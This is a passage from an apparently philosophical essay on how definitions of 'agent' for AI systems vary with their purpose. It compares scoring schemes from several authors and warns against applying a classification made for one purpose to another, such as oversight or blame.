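A definition with a single condition is easy to state but may exclude systems that matter. A program that trades shares by a rule it learnt last year could ruin its owner, but if it can't respond to a change in how the market works, Kenton and colleagues would not call it an agent. If we count the process that made the program as part of the system, we have to count a thermostat's designers as part of the thermostat on the same grounds.

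When a definition lists several dimensions of agency, someone has to decide how much each one counts. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also scored Waymo's self-driving car, giving it 4 for autonomy, efficacy and goal complexity and 2 for generality. If a regulator adds the scores, the car gets 14, Claude with tools 13, ChatGPT-3.5 10, AlphaGo 7 and the thermostat 6. If she counts generality three times, Claude gets 19 and the car 18. If she instead requires at least 3 on every scale, only Claude qualifies as an agent. The car, the only one of the five that could run somebody over, is excluded because it can only drive.

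Kasirzadeh and Gabriel score autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality separately, and use each scale for a different decision. More autonomy calls for closer monitoring, more efficacy for stricter safety measures, and more complex goals for better ways of checking what the system is pursuing. Generality helps to decide whether rules for one industry are enough. This approach is sensible because a hospital rarely needs to know whether its software is an agent, but it does need to know whether the software can change a prescription without approval. Each decision still needs its own threshold, as does any family of cases when someone has to decide what belongs in it.

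### Definitions for a purpose

Chan and colleagues say that their definition of agency applies only to algorithmic systems, not to people or anything else. Similarly, when an army fixes a pace at 75 centimetres, it isn't correcting people who measure their gardens in paces. One can object that the definition is useless for anticipating harm, but not that it gets the word "agency" wrong.

Barandiaran and Almendros reject the idea that convention settles what language models are, so their denial that these models are agents conflicts with any account on which a system's behaviour is enough to make it an agent. Kenton and colleagues take an intermediate position. They want a definition for analysing the safety of AI systems, but they check it against our judgments about rocks and people, and they would surely revise it if it implied that people weren't agents.

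Agency is also less of an everyday concept than understanding or intention. People rarely call someone an agent except as a job title, such as "estate agent" or "secret agent". We do say that people *do* things, but we say just as readily that a thermostat turned the heating off or a rock blocked the pipe. So a definition of "agent" can't be wrong about ordinary usage in the way that a definition of "intentionally" can, and most disputes about whether a language model is an agent are better treated as disputes about the purpose of the classification.

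Problems arise when someone decides whether a system is an agent under one definition, then uses the answer for another purpose. A company might read that its software isn't an agent in the sense that a bacterium is, and conclude that nobody needs to watch it. Barandiaran and Almendros don't think this follows, and warn that people who dismiss language models as mere statistics overlook what such systems can do. Another company might call its software an agent because it works unsupervised, then suggest after an accident that the agent was to blame. That would require a definition of agency that includes responsibility, but Chan and colleagues expressly leave responsibility with people.
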